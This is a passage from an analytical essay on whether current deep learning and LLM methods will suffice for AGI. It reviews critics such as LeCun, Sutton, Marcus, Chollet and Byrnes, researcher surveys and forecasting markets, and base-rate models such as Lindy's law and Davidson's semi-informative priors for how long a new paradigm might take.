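LeCun's best-known argument against predicting tokens is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.001, that is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent after 5,000. But the errors are not independent, since a model can correct its earlier mistakes. Models that write long chains of thought do better on hard problems than models that answer immediately, whereas the formula implies they should do worse.

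His argument about detail is stronger. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera moves across a forest, the position of each leaf is unpredictable and mostly irrelevant, so a model trained to predict every pixel wastes much of its computation.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another encoder does the same for a hidden part, and a third network, the predictor, tries to predict that summary from the visible one. In simple form:

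error = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖²

Here x is the visible part, y the hidden part, E and E′ the encoders, and P the predictor. Training reduces the distance between the two summaries, so the encoders can leave out the leaves. They could also reduce the error to zero by producing the same summary for every video. To prevent this, developers can make E′ a slowly changing copy of E instead of training it directly.

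To plan, the system also gives the predictor a possible action. It predicts the results of many sequences of actions, chooses the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal, carries out the first action and then plans again. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories that were not in the recordings could then pick up and move unfamiliar objects, with success rates of 65 to 80 percent in Meta's tests.

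The result is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models that predict the effects of actions much more generally. In principle, such a model could also break an office goal, like entering a new market, into smaller steps. Transformer describes this use as theoretical and says that planning by simulation is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

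LLMs may also acquire world models without being designed to. A transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the moves the transformer predicted changed to match. A board game is far simpler than a factory or a market, but the result shows that predicting tokens can produce a model of what the tokens describe. LeCun's own proposal also departs less from current methods than it sounds, since V-JEPA 2 is a set of transformers trained by deep learning.

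### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is known for the "Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat methods built on human knowledge. He disagrees with the many people who take LLMs as proof of this because, he argues, an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation rather than what would happen if it acted. He wants agents that have goals and keep learning from the consequences of their actions for as long as they run.

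Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method for this in the 1980s called temporal difference learning, in which an agent revises a prediction as soon as a better one is available. Suppose a driver expects to get home in 30 minutes. After 10 minutes she hits a traffic jam and expects the rest of the trip to take 35, for a total of 45. With a step size of 0.1, she raises her estimate for future trips to 30 + 0.1 × (45 − 30), or 31.5 minutes, before she gets home. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm.

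The best evidence for Sutton's view comes from Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had started from human games. But Go has exact rules, and a program can replay it millions of times. In most work, an agent starting from nothing would almost never do anything worth rewarding. An LLM that has learned from human text can write a program that sometimes works, which gives reinforcement learning something to improve. Current methods therefore include goals and consequences, though only during training. Sutton's remaining objection, which is close to Patel's, is that this learning stops when the model goes into use.

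Sutton also thinks deep learning itself needs repair. In 2024, he and his colleagues reported that networks which keep training on new tasks gradually lose their ability to learn, even when they don't need to remember the old ones. In one experiment, a network's accuracy at telling two kinds of image apart fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. The researchers prevented the decline by regularly resetting a few little-used units to random weights, which changes how the network learns but is still deep learning.

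Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks a larger change is needed. In his view, most of the human brain starts with little knowledge and learns throughout life, while older regions provide the drives that steer it. He expects human-level AI to need a similar learning algorithm, and he argues that an LLM can't acquire one by imitating people. Suppose an LLM were trained to copy the moves of a program that is learning a video game by trial and error. To match the program's play a month later, the LLM would have to work out, without changing its own weights, everything the program had learned by changing its weights.

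A common reply is that LLMs now do more than imitate, because reinforcement learning can train them to take notes and use them well. Byrnes treats that as a separate question. He expects LLMs to keep struggling with work that depends on many connected ideas found nowhere on the internet, such as the design decisions a new company has built up. *Learning on the Job* shows that notes can help a model whose weights are fixed, but its tasks are much simpler than the work Byrnes describes. Nobody has built the algorithm he has in mind, so it can't yet be compared directly with LLMs.

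### Combining symbols and networks

Marcus argues that neural networks don't reliably learn rules that hold for every case. In the 1990s, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, which a one-line computer program can do for any number. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0, and they got the last digit wrong when he tested them on odd numbers. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input on its connection, and the last input was always 0, so the weights on its connections never changed.

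LLMs train on so much text that they have usually seen something similar to what a user asks, but Marcus expects them to fail when they haven't. The symbolic systems he wants to add would apply explicit rules to such cases. LLMs can now write and run short programs, which Marcus has claimed as support for his position. If he is right about that, current methods already include some of what he thought they lacked.

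François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He thinks deep learning is good at recognising patterns but needs far too many examples to learn a new procedure. His company, Ndea, aims to combine deep learning with program synthesis, which searches for a short program that explains a few examples. This search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are 50^10, or about 10^17, programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 3^10, or 59,049, programs would remain.

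Developers have already built something similar with LLMs. Genewein and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the LLM builds on the best ones. These systems have discovered new algorithms and mathematical constructions. Their success supports Chollet's belief in guided search, but it also suggests that an LLM can guide the search, at least where a computer can score the results. LLM-based systems have also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, which weakens his claim that they can't handle unfamiliar problems.

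### Whether automated research would make the gaps irrelevant

Kokotajlo thinks that current systems could automate AI research without human-level continual learning or data efficiency, and that the missing methods would soon follow. The systems could compensate by keeping large collections of notes, receiving new weights regularly and quickly building training tasks for whatever they do badly.

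This argument makes the date of AGI depend less on whether current methods suffice for it. It doesn't raise the probability that they suffice, since a new method would still have to come first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that AGI needs something current methods lack. If it does, she gives a 50 percent chance that current methods can still automate AI research, and a 70 percent chance that automated research would then find the missing piece quickly. The chance that a piece is missing and automated research doesn't find it quickly is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), or 39 percent.

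Critics can answer that AI systems may be unable to invent the abilities they lack. Full-scale training runs are too expensive to repeat a thousand times, and their results are often hard to interpret, so AI research itself depends on learning from little data. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but showed poor research judgment. If such judgment depends on the missing abilities, her figures of 50 and 70 percent are both too high.

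Some of the missing abilities are easier to test than that objection implies. A program can teach a model twenty facts and count how many it remembers, so automated agents could try thousands of ways to reduce forgetting. But tests that are easy to run can mislead these agents. O'Neill and colleagues tried a method that keeps successive changes to the weights from overlapping. It cut the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the method and 44.4 percent without it, too small a difference to show that it had helped. An agent rewarded for reducing overlap would have counted this as a success. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement may stall if reliable evaluation can't keep pace.

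Human researchers would probably still be involved at first. They could choose the directions while AI did the engineering, so current systems might speed up the search even if they couldn't run it. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for problems with a clear test, such as forgetting, and weakest for proposals like Byrnes's, where nobody knows exactly what the automated researchers should build.

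### What each critic would replace

Of the six critics discussed here, Patel, LeCun and Sutton propose changes that stay within deep learning. Marcus and Chollet would keep deep learning as one part of a larger system, and only Byrnes's proposal might do without it. A forecaster who finds all six persuasive should therefore lower her probability that LLMs will be enough for transformative AI much more than her probability that deep learning will be.

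| Critic | What current methods lack | Proposed change | Highest level replaced | Role left for deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Learning on the job | Update the weights from experience in use | Current training recipe | Unchanged |
| LeCun | A model of the world for planning | Predict abstract summaries instead of tokens | LLMs | Trains every part of the system |
| Sutton | Goals and lifelong learning from consequences | Agents that keep learning by reinforcement | LLMs | Central, with changes to how networks learn |
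| Marcus | Reliable use of general rules | Join networks to symbolic systems | Deep learning as a complete method | One component |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Search for programs, guided by networks | Deep learning as a complete method | Guides the search |
| Byrnes | Learning throughout life, as the brain does | A brain-like learning algorithm | LLMs, and possibly deep learning | Depends on how far the brain's algorithm differs from it |

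## What researchers believe, and how far it can set the probability

We can't infer from six prominent critics how common their doubts are among researchers. Several surveys and forecasting questions address more directly whether today's methods will be enough. Some answers suggest that success is unlikely and others that it is nearly certain, largely because the questions differ.

### Surveys of researchers

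In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute interviewed 25 experts about what might stop deep learning from producing high-level machine intelligence. She defined this as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. Together, the experts named 40 limitations of deep learning, including vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs and a lack of conscious perception.

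The list of 40 limitations is weaker evidence against deep learning than its length suggests, because Cremer asked for limitations, some of them overlap, and others apply to AI in general. She also chose the experts for the variety of their arguments, so the share who held each view means little. The interviews are more useful for showing what divided people who knew the same facts. Optimists thought researchers might already have all the basic insights and need only more computing power and trial and error. Pessimists saw the same weaknesses and expected that essential insights were missing. For example, they disagreed about whether networks form abstract concepts and whether planning would emerge in a complex enough environment. They also disagreed about what counts as deep learning.

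In a widely quoted survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

Respondents chose which topics to answer, so fewer than 475 people may have answered the AGI question. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 percent answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76 percent figure is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people. The usual margin of error would then be 5 to 7 percentage points either way, but who chose to answer matters more.

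Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Many respondents therefore seem to have shared Marcus's view that neural networks need to be combined with another kind of technique, which may help explain their other answers.

### Forecasting questions

In *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for the probability that it will be. By about October 2024, 267 forecasters had answered, and their median was 95 percent and their mean 85 percent. A minority of strong doubters could account for the difference. For example, if six in seven forecasters said 95 percent and the seventh said 25 percent, the mean would be 85 percent. The choice of average matters because the implied chance that the first AGI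 will be based on something other than deep learning is 5 percent by the median and 15 percent by the mean.

A play-money market on the site Manifold, *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, stood at 39 percent in December 2025. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. Only about eight people seem to have traded in it, and its creator planned to decide personally whether a system was superintelligent and to hold a poll on whether it was an LLM. The price is therefore closer to the opinion of a small group than to a survey.

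| Question | Who answered | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits deep learning's ability to reach high-level machine intelligence? | Cremer's 25 experts | 2019 to early 2020 | 40 limitations, no probability |
| Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | Respondents to the AAAI survey | Published March 2025 | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Will the first AGI be based on deep learning? | 267 Metaculus forecasters | About October 2024 | Median 95%, mean 85% |
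| Will the first superintelligence be an LLM? | A handful of Manifold traders | December 2025 | 39% |

### How the wording changes the answer

The same person could doubt that scaling up current approaches will yield AGI, give LLMs an even chance, and be nearly certain that the first AGI will use deep learning. LeCun's views are close to this. Communications of the ACM reported that he was the most optimistic member of a panel on deep learning at the 9th Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where he said that most claims about what deep learning could not do had proved false within a few years. Yet he is also one of the best-known sceptics about LLMs.

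People who repeat the AAAI result often change the question. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, writes that about three quarters of experts doubt that scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. That is a fair inference, since anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches will work should also doubt that scaling LLMs will. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, doesn't follow from the result because it drops the word "scaling". A respondent could doubt that scaling alone is enough and still expect an LLM with better memory and a new stage of training to become AGI.

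Questions about the "first" AGI or superintelligence have a different problem, because LLMs might be able to reach superintelligence even if another method gets there first. If there is a 60 percent chance that LLMs can reach it and, in that case, a one-in-three chance that another method does so first, the chance that the first superintelligence is an LLM is only 40 percent. The market's 39 percent is therefore compatible with a much higher probability that LLMs suffice. One commenter on the market also expected people to build AGI and AGI to build the superintelligence, in which case the superintelligence's design would be weak evidence about which methods suffice for AGI.

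The word "first" can also push answers up. Nobody can identify the first AGI unless AGI arrives, so forecasters may think mainly of futures in which it arrives fairly soon. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that deep learning suffices. If it does, AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and if it doesn't, a 30 percent chance. Among the futures with AGI by 2050, deep learning produced it in:

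(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82

A forecaster who reads the resulting 82 percent as the probability that deep learning suffices would be 22 points too high.

Asking whether LLMs *can* reach AGI avoids both problems but creates others. In the comments on *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, another Manifold market, traders asked whether a model that handles images still counts as an LLM, and whether an agent that combines an LLM with separately programmed memory counts. One trader pointed out that the market would probably never resolve to "no", because a larger or better LLM might still succeed later.

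The poll question closest to the sufficiency probability *p*, the chance that current methods with ordinary improvements reach the target, comes from an online poll that predates the current generation of systems. The poll asked whether AGI would come from deep learning "with small variations", without further insights as important as deep learning itself. Respondents had to decide what counted as a small variation, but the wording made clear that improvements were allowed.

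### RAND's three groups

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect today's designs, with more computing power, small improvements and help from AI with research, to produce AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough by itself. The less sceptical of them expect targeted design changes to bring AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while the more sceptical expect to wait until the 2050s or later for a new paradigm. "Economic sceptics" may accept early dates for AGI but expect regulation, slow-moving organisations and a lack of robots to delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later.

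The third group's doubts are about the economy rather than AI methods, so they could lower the probability of transformative AI by a given date but should not lower *p* for AGI. The researchers describe the groups as ideal types and don't count how many experts belong to each, so the grouping can't set a probability either.

It also ties opinions about methods too closely to dates. *AI 2027* is the report's main example of scaling maximalism, but Kokotajlo, its best-known author, thinks it plausible that current systems lack abilities that AGI needs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is a clearer counterexample. According to *AGI Forecasting*, a newsletter article from January 2026, he gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2030 although he thinks today's LLMs cannot keep learning after deployment. If AGI needs that ability, he must think there is at least an even chance that researchers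 will add it by 2030.

### What laboratory leaders have said

In March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that "there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one word at a time. Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

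Altman's quoted words are weaker than Marcus's headline. He predicted that a better architecture exists, which could be true even if transformers can also reach AGI, more slowly or at greater cost. His comparison also suggests a modest paradigm change, because LSTMs and transformers are both deep learning. He suggested using AI to look for the new architecture, so he may expect current methods to help find their replacement.

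Ilya Sutskever has gone further than Altman, claiming that something essential is missing from current models. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He thought models generalise far worse than people, and he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

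Anthropic's Dario Amodei is at the other end of the range of views. Sarma and colleagues cite his prediction, made at Davos in January 2026, that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects AI that is good at programming and research to build the next generation of models, which would speed up development of the generation after that.

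Marcus takes the statements by Altman, Hassabis, Sutskever and others as a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling. He may be right, but he also counts LeCun, who had doubted LLMs for years and so didn't change his mind. Developers also already rely heavily on reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, so a leader who says that bigger pretraining runs are not enough may be describing what his own company does. Such statements should lower *p* only if they concern what current methods can achieve after ordinary improvements.

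### From survey answers to a range for *p*

To use the AAAI result, a forecaster first has to turn a share of people into a probability. The 76 percent doesn't mean that respondents gave current approaches a 24 percent chance. Someone who answers "unlikely" might have 5 percent in mind or 25 percent. Suppose the 76 percent who chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" would have given probabilities that average between 5 and 25 percent, and the remaining 24 percent would have averaged between 50 and 80 percent. The average across everyone is then between:

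0.76 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.16

0.76 × 0.25 + 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.38

That is a probability that scaling alone is enough. If *s* is this probability and *q* is the chance that ordinary improvements supply whatever scaling can't, then:

*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

With *q* between 20 and 50 percent, *p* ranges from 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.33 to 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.69. So even when a survey seems to show that researchers have largely rejected current methods, *p* could be anywhere from one third to more than two thirds. The upper end is below the 85 percent mean for deep learning on Metaculus, as it should be, because deep learning could also succeed through a change too large to count toward *p*.

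Researchers disagree widely, which averages like these don't show. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. Solving one of these problems is a far clearer target than AGI, so opinions about *p* probably vary at least as much.

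However, the confidence of individual researchers doesn't justify a *p* close to zero. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1 percent and is over 95 percent confident in that estimate. But if the estimate has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and AGI would have a 10 percent chance in that case, the overall chance is at least 0.5 percent. One of Cremer's more optimistic interviewees similarly argued that anyone who gives a tiny probability to AI within ten years must be over 99 percent sure that many rival accounts of progress are wrong.

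### Selection and incentives

The AAAI respondents and the Metaculus forecasters probably differ in ways that affect their answers. Most of the AAAI respondents work in universities, which rarely have the computing power to train a leading model, and many value the symbolic methods that the society's members have studied for decades. People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus may be more impressed by recent progress than the average researcher. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about expert surveys, since optimists about a field are more likely to join it.

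Reweighting the AAAI survey shows how much respondents' employment might matter. Suppose half of the corporate researchers doubted that scaling would work, and 82 percent of everyone else did. With 19 percent of respondents in corporate research, the total would be 76 percent, as reported. If half the sample had been corporate, the total would have been 66 percent, so the sceptical majority doesn't necessarily result from surveying too many academics. Reweighting can't correct for the people who skipped the question.

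Laboratory leaders see unpublished results before anyone else, so their opinions deserve some extra weight, but they also have more to gain from being believed. Sarma and colleagues point out that the boldest predictions often come from the companies that invest the most, so this spending is not independent support for the predictions. A company may also spend heavily because it fears the consequences of a rival succeeding first. Those who call for new ideas have interests too. Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have all founded companies that depend on finding something better than today's LLMs.

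### What the older answers are still worth

Cremer's interviews came before GPT-3, and the AAAI survey came before LLMs won gold medals in mathematics or solved the games in ARC-AGI-3. Later results undermine some of the respondents' reasons more than others. One of Cremer's pessimists thought that deep learning worked well only with large amounts of labelled data and fairly well-defined tasks. LLMs have largely overcome the first limit by learning from unlabelled text, but critics today still describe something like the second. Her interview guide included a question about why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. Agents now write entire papers, but reviewers reject the papers for poor judgment.

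The AAAI respondents' views on symbolic reasoning have held up less well. Four months after the report came out, systems that reasoned in ordinary language won the gold medals. Respondents who doubted current approaches mainly because networks couldn't reason should have changed their answers considerably, though those who doubted them because a model's weights are frozen after training have had much less reason to change theirs.

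The meaning of "current approaches" has changed too. When AAAI ran its survey, developers had only begun to train models to reason at length. A respondent who correctly judged that the methods of 2024 would not scale to AGI was not judging the methods of late 2026.

A forecaster can update the range of 33 to 69 percent on the later benchmark results. With the same illustrative likelihoods as before (90 percent if current methods suffice and 60 percent if not), the range rises to 42 to 77 percent. She should be more careful about lowering it again for weaknesses such as frozen weights or poor data efficiency. The respondents knew about these weaknesses when they answered, so the 76 percent already reflects them. Only evidence that the weaknesses are proving harder to fix than the respondents expected would count as new.

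## How long it may take to find a new paradigm

If current methods fall short, transformative AI cannot be built until someone finds a method that is good enough. To estimate how long that might take, forecasters have looked at how long present methods have lasted, how often the field has changed its methods, and how long other ambitious research took. Their answers range from a few years to more than a century, largely because they are estimating different events.

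### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, starts from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a number of years will probably last about as many again. One justification is that we have no reason to think we are seeing the thing at a special moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Something of age *a* lasts more than *t* further years only if that share is below *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*), so:

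P(lasts more than *t* years) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

Transformers were 9 years old in 2026. The formula equals one half when *t* is 9, which gives an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years. It equals three quarters when *t* is 3, which gives a 25 percent chance within three. Deep learning, at 16, gives 16 years and about 5. The same calculation works for everything on Alexander's list of landmark discoveries on the road to LLMs:

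| Discovery | Date | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a comparable advance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | About 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a network with layers between input and output) | 1967 | 59 | 20 | 59 | 177 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 5 | 16 | 48 |
| Transformers and LLMs | 2017 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
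| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 12 |
| Chain of thought and run-time reasoning | 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |

Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as LLMs or deep learning should give that advance a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about when people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI. But anyone who uses this estimate also has to accept the same formula's 25 percent chance that nothing as important as LLMs appears for 27 years, and its 10 percent chance that nothing does for 81 years.

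A forecaster also has to choose which row of the table to use. Patel wants a change to the training recipe, which belongs near the bottom. LeCun would replace LLMs, and Marcus would go beyond deep learning. Moving from the last row to the deep-learning row makes every wait eight times as long.

The rule would have done poorly during the longest gap on the list, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. In 1968, it would have given an even chance of a comparable advance by 1969. In 2009, it would have given an even chance that the wait would last until at least 2051.

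### Laplace's rule and Davidson's forecast

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. His answer was (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). It amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, with each year of failure in place of a sunrise. Counting from 1956, the field had failed for 64 years by 2020. The chance of failing again was 65/66 in the next year, 66/67 in the year after, and so on. Over the 16 years to 2036, nearly all the terms cancel:

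65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Lindy's law, with an age of 64, also gives a 0.80 chance of no AGI by then (64 ÷ 80). The two formulas are almost the same, and neither includes any information about AI except how long people have been trying to build it.

Davidson thinks 20 percent is too high. At the start of AI research, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Using monthly instead of yearly trials raises the 91 percent to 99 percent.

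His "semi-informative" version adds a judgment about how hard the problem looked at the start. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *F*, then after *n* failed years:

P(AGI within *t* years) = *t* ÷ (*F* + *n* + *t* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *F* is 2. Davidson's central choice of 300 gives 16 ÷ 379, or a 4.2 percent chance by 2036. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable, raises this only to 4.8 percent.

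He chose *F* by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. He lists 11 ambitious technologies and advances that scientific fields eventually achieved, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because he chose only successes, he adjusts for the failures he left out, and his cautious estimate is a 1 in 300 chance per year. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he puts the chance of AGI in any one year below 1 in 130. He calls all these comparisons weak and would accept any value of *F* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

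Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years, which raised his central estimate to 8 percent, and counting computing power, which raised it to 15 percent. He weighted the three versions equally, allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and settled on a probability of about 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent. *Literature review of TAI timelines* puts the median of his forecast after 2100, compared with 2052 for the biological anchors forecast.

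In the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the framework, one reader calls the framework useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" from which to estimate the odds of later ones. Davidson argues that nobody has to believe in literal trials, because the formula is a way of spreading probability over the total time AGI might take, and one can judge the result directly. For instance, setting *F* at 300 implies that AGI had a 25 percent chance of arriving within the first century of research. This answers the complaint about trials, but the choice of comparisons still determines the result.

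The more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that his method ignores how close AI has come. This is partly an advantage when estimating what happens if current methods fail, because their achievements may be a poor guide to their replacement. His estimate also covers the whole wait for AGI, including the time needed to develop a new method after finding it. If the forecast starts at the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in the following ten years. Lindy's law gives a 53 percent chance of an advance as large as LLMs in the same period. Both numbers can be reasonable, because an advance that large might still fall far short of AGI.

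### Counting past shifts

Another approach is to count how often shifts have happened and assume that they keep happening at the same average rate. This is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a discovery in the next year stays the same however long the wait has already been. If the rate is *r* per year:

P(at least one discovery within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

Alexander's list gives very different rates depending on what a forecaster includes. In the table, 1956 stands for the start of work on neural networks, and each total excludes the discovery that begins the period.

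| Shifts counted | Average wait | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, human feedback and chain of thought, since 2010 | 5 years | 4 years | 85% |
| All five shifts since 1956 | 14 | 10 | 51% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and LLMs, since 1956 | 23 | 16 | 35% |
| Deep learning only, since 1956 | 70 | 49 | 13% |

Even a forecaster who is sure which row applies has few events to work with. Three shifts in 16 years give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 26 years for the average wait.

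The list was also compiled in hindsight by tracing the path to LLMs, so it leaves out ideas that dominated the field for years but did not lead to them, such as the rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010, although the method that lets deep networks adjust their inner layers became widely known in 1986. Half of the six entries date from the last decade, perhaps because progress has sped up or because recent changes look larger now than they will later. A list written in 2050 might leave out chatbots trained on human feedback.

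A constant rate and Lindy's law give similar estimates for the near future but not for the distant future. At a rate of one discovery every 9 years, the chance of a discovery reaches 25 percent after 2.6 years, close to the 3 years under Lindy's law. But the chance of no discovery within 30 years is less than 4 percent at the constant rate, compared with 23 percent under Lindy's law.

They differ because using a constant rate means assuming the pace of discovery is known. Suppose a forecaster instead gives equal weight to all four rows of the table. Her chance of a discovery within ten years is their average, 46 percent. If ten years pass without a discovery, the fast rates look less plausible, and her chance for the following ten years falls to 33 percent. Lindy's law behaves the same way because it results from averaging over a very wide range of possible rates. Its long tail is therefore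 more reasonable than the short tail of any single rate for someone who doesn't know how fast paradigms arrive.

### A growing field and harder ideas

More people work on AI now than in 1967, which should make discoveries come faster. But if researchers find the easy ideas first, each new one takes more work. Davidson uses a standard model from the economist Charles Jones to combine the two effects:

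rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level the technology has reached, and δ is a constant. If φ is negative, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Davidson keeps φ below 1 because, through the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. He also assumes that each 1 percent improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so each 1 percent increase in the total research done so far also has a constant chance of producing it.

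To see what this means for paradigms, suppose total research on AI grows by 11.4 percent a year, which is how fast the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew over the two decades before Davidson wrote. Between 2017 and 2026, the total would have grown 2.6-fold. If another advance as large as LLMs needs another 2.6-fold increase, the wait depends on how fast research grows from here:

| Annual growth in total research | Years until the next 2.6-fold increase |
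|---|---|
| 3% | 33 |
| 11.4% | 9 |
| 30% | 3.7 |

If new ideas didn't get harder to find, the next advance would need as many researcher-years as the field put in between 2017 and 2026. With the number of researchers growing 11.4 percent a year, that would take about four and a half years.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes the same comparison without the mathematics. He thinks that the growth of a field and the growing difficulty of its problems usually cancel out, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He expects the next AI paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier science and AI systems will soon join them. He therefore calls the law "a useful upper bound". The growth in researchers supports this less than it seems to, because the field was already growing fast between 2017 and 2026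 and still went nine years without an advance that Alexander ranks with LLMs. In Davidson's model, the wait stays the same if growth is fast but steady, and gets shorter only if growth speeds up.

A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* concludes from the field's growth that a typical person who asks when AI will arrive should expect it within six and a half years. More people ask this question as AI approaches, and if their number grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks does so during the last doubling before it arrives. At 11.4 percent growth, the number doubles every six and a half years. But someone in 1980 could have reasoned the same way and been wrong. Most people who use the argument will be right only because most of them live shortly before AI arrives, and no one can learn from the argument whether she is one of them.

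Both calculations also count every researcher as part of the search, although most of the field's recent growth has probably gone into improving LLMs. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten expects the full effort to begin only if scaling stalls. Alexander thinks developers would then spend a few months trying proposals they already have. On this view, someone may already have made the discovery, and developers would only need to recognise it. The history of deep learning partly supports him, since its basic ingredients existed decades before 2010, when faster computers helped show what they could do. Companies now have far more computing power for testing old ideas. But a stall could also frighten investors. If they withdrew, research would grow more slowly just as the search became urgent, and the 3 percent row of the table would be a better guide than the 30 percent row.

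### Whether AI systems speed up the search

The strongest reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems have begun to do AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* suggests that a feedback loop could produce three to five years of algorithmic progress in less than one. Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that automated research will lead to runaway acceleration.

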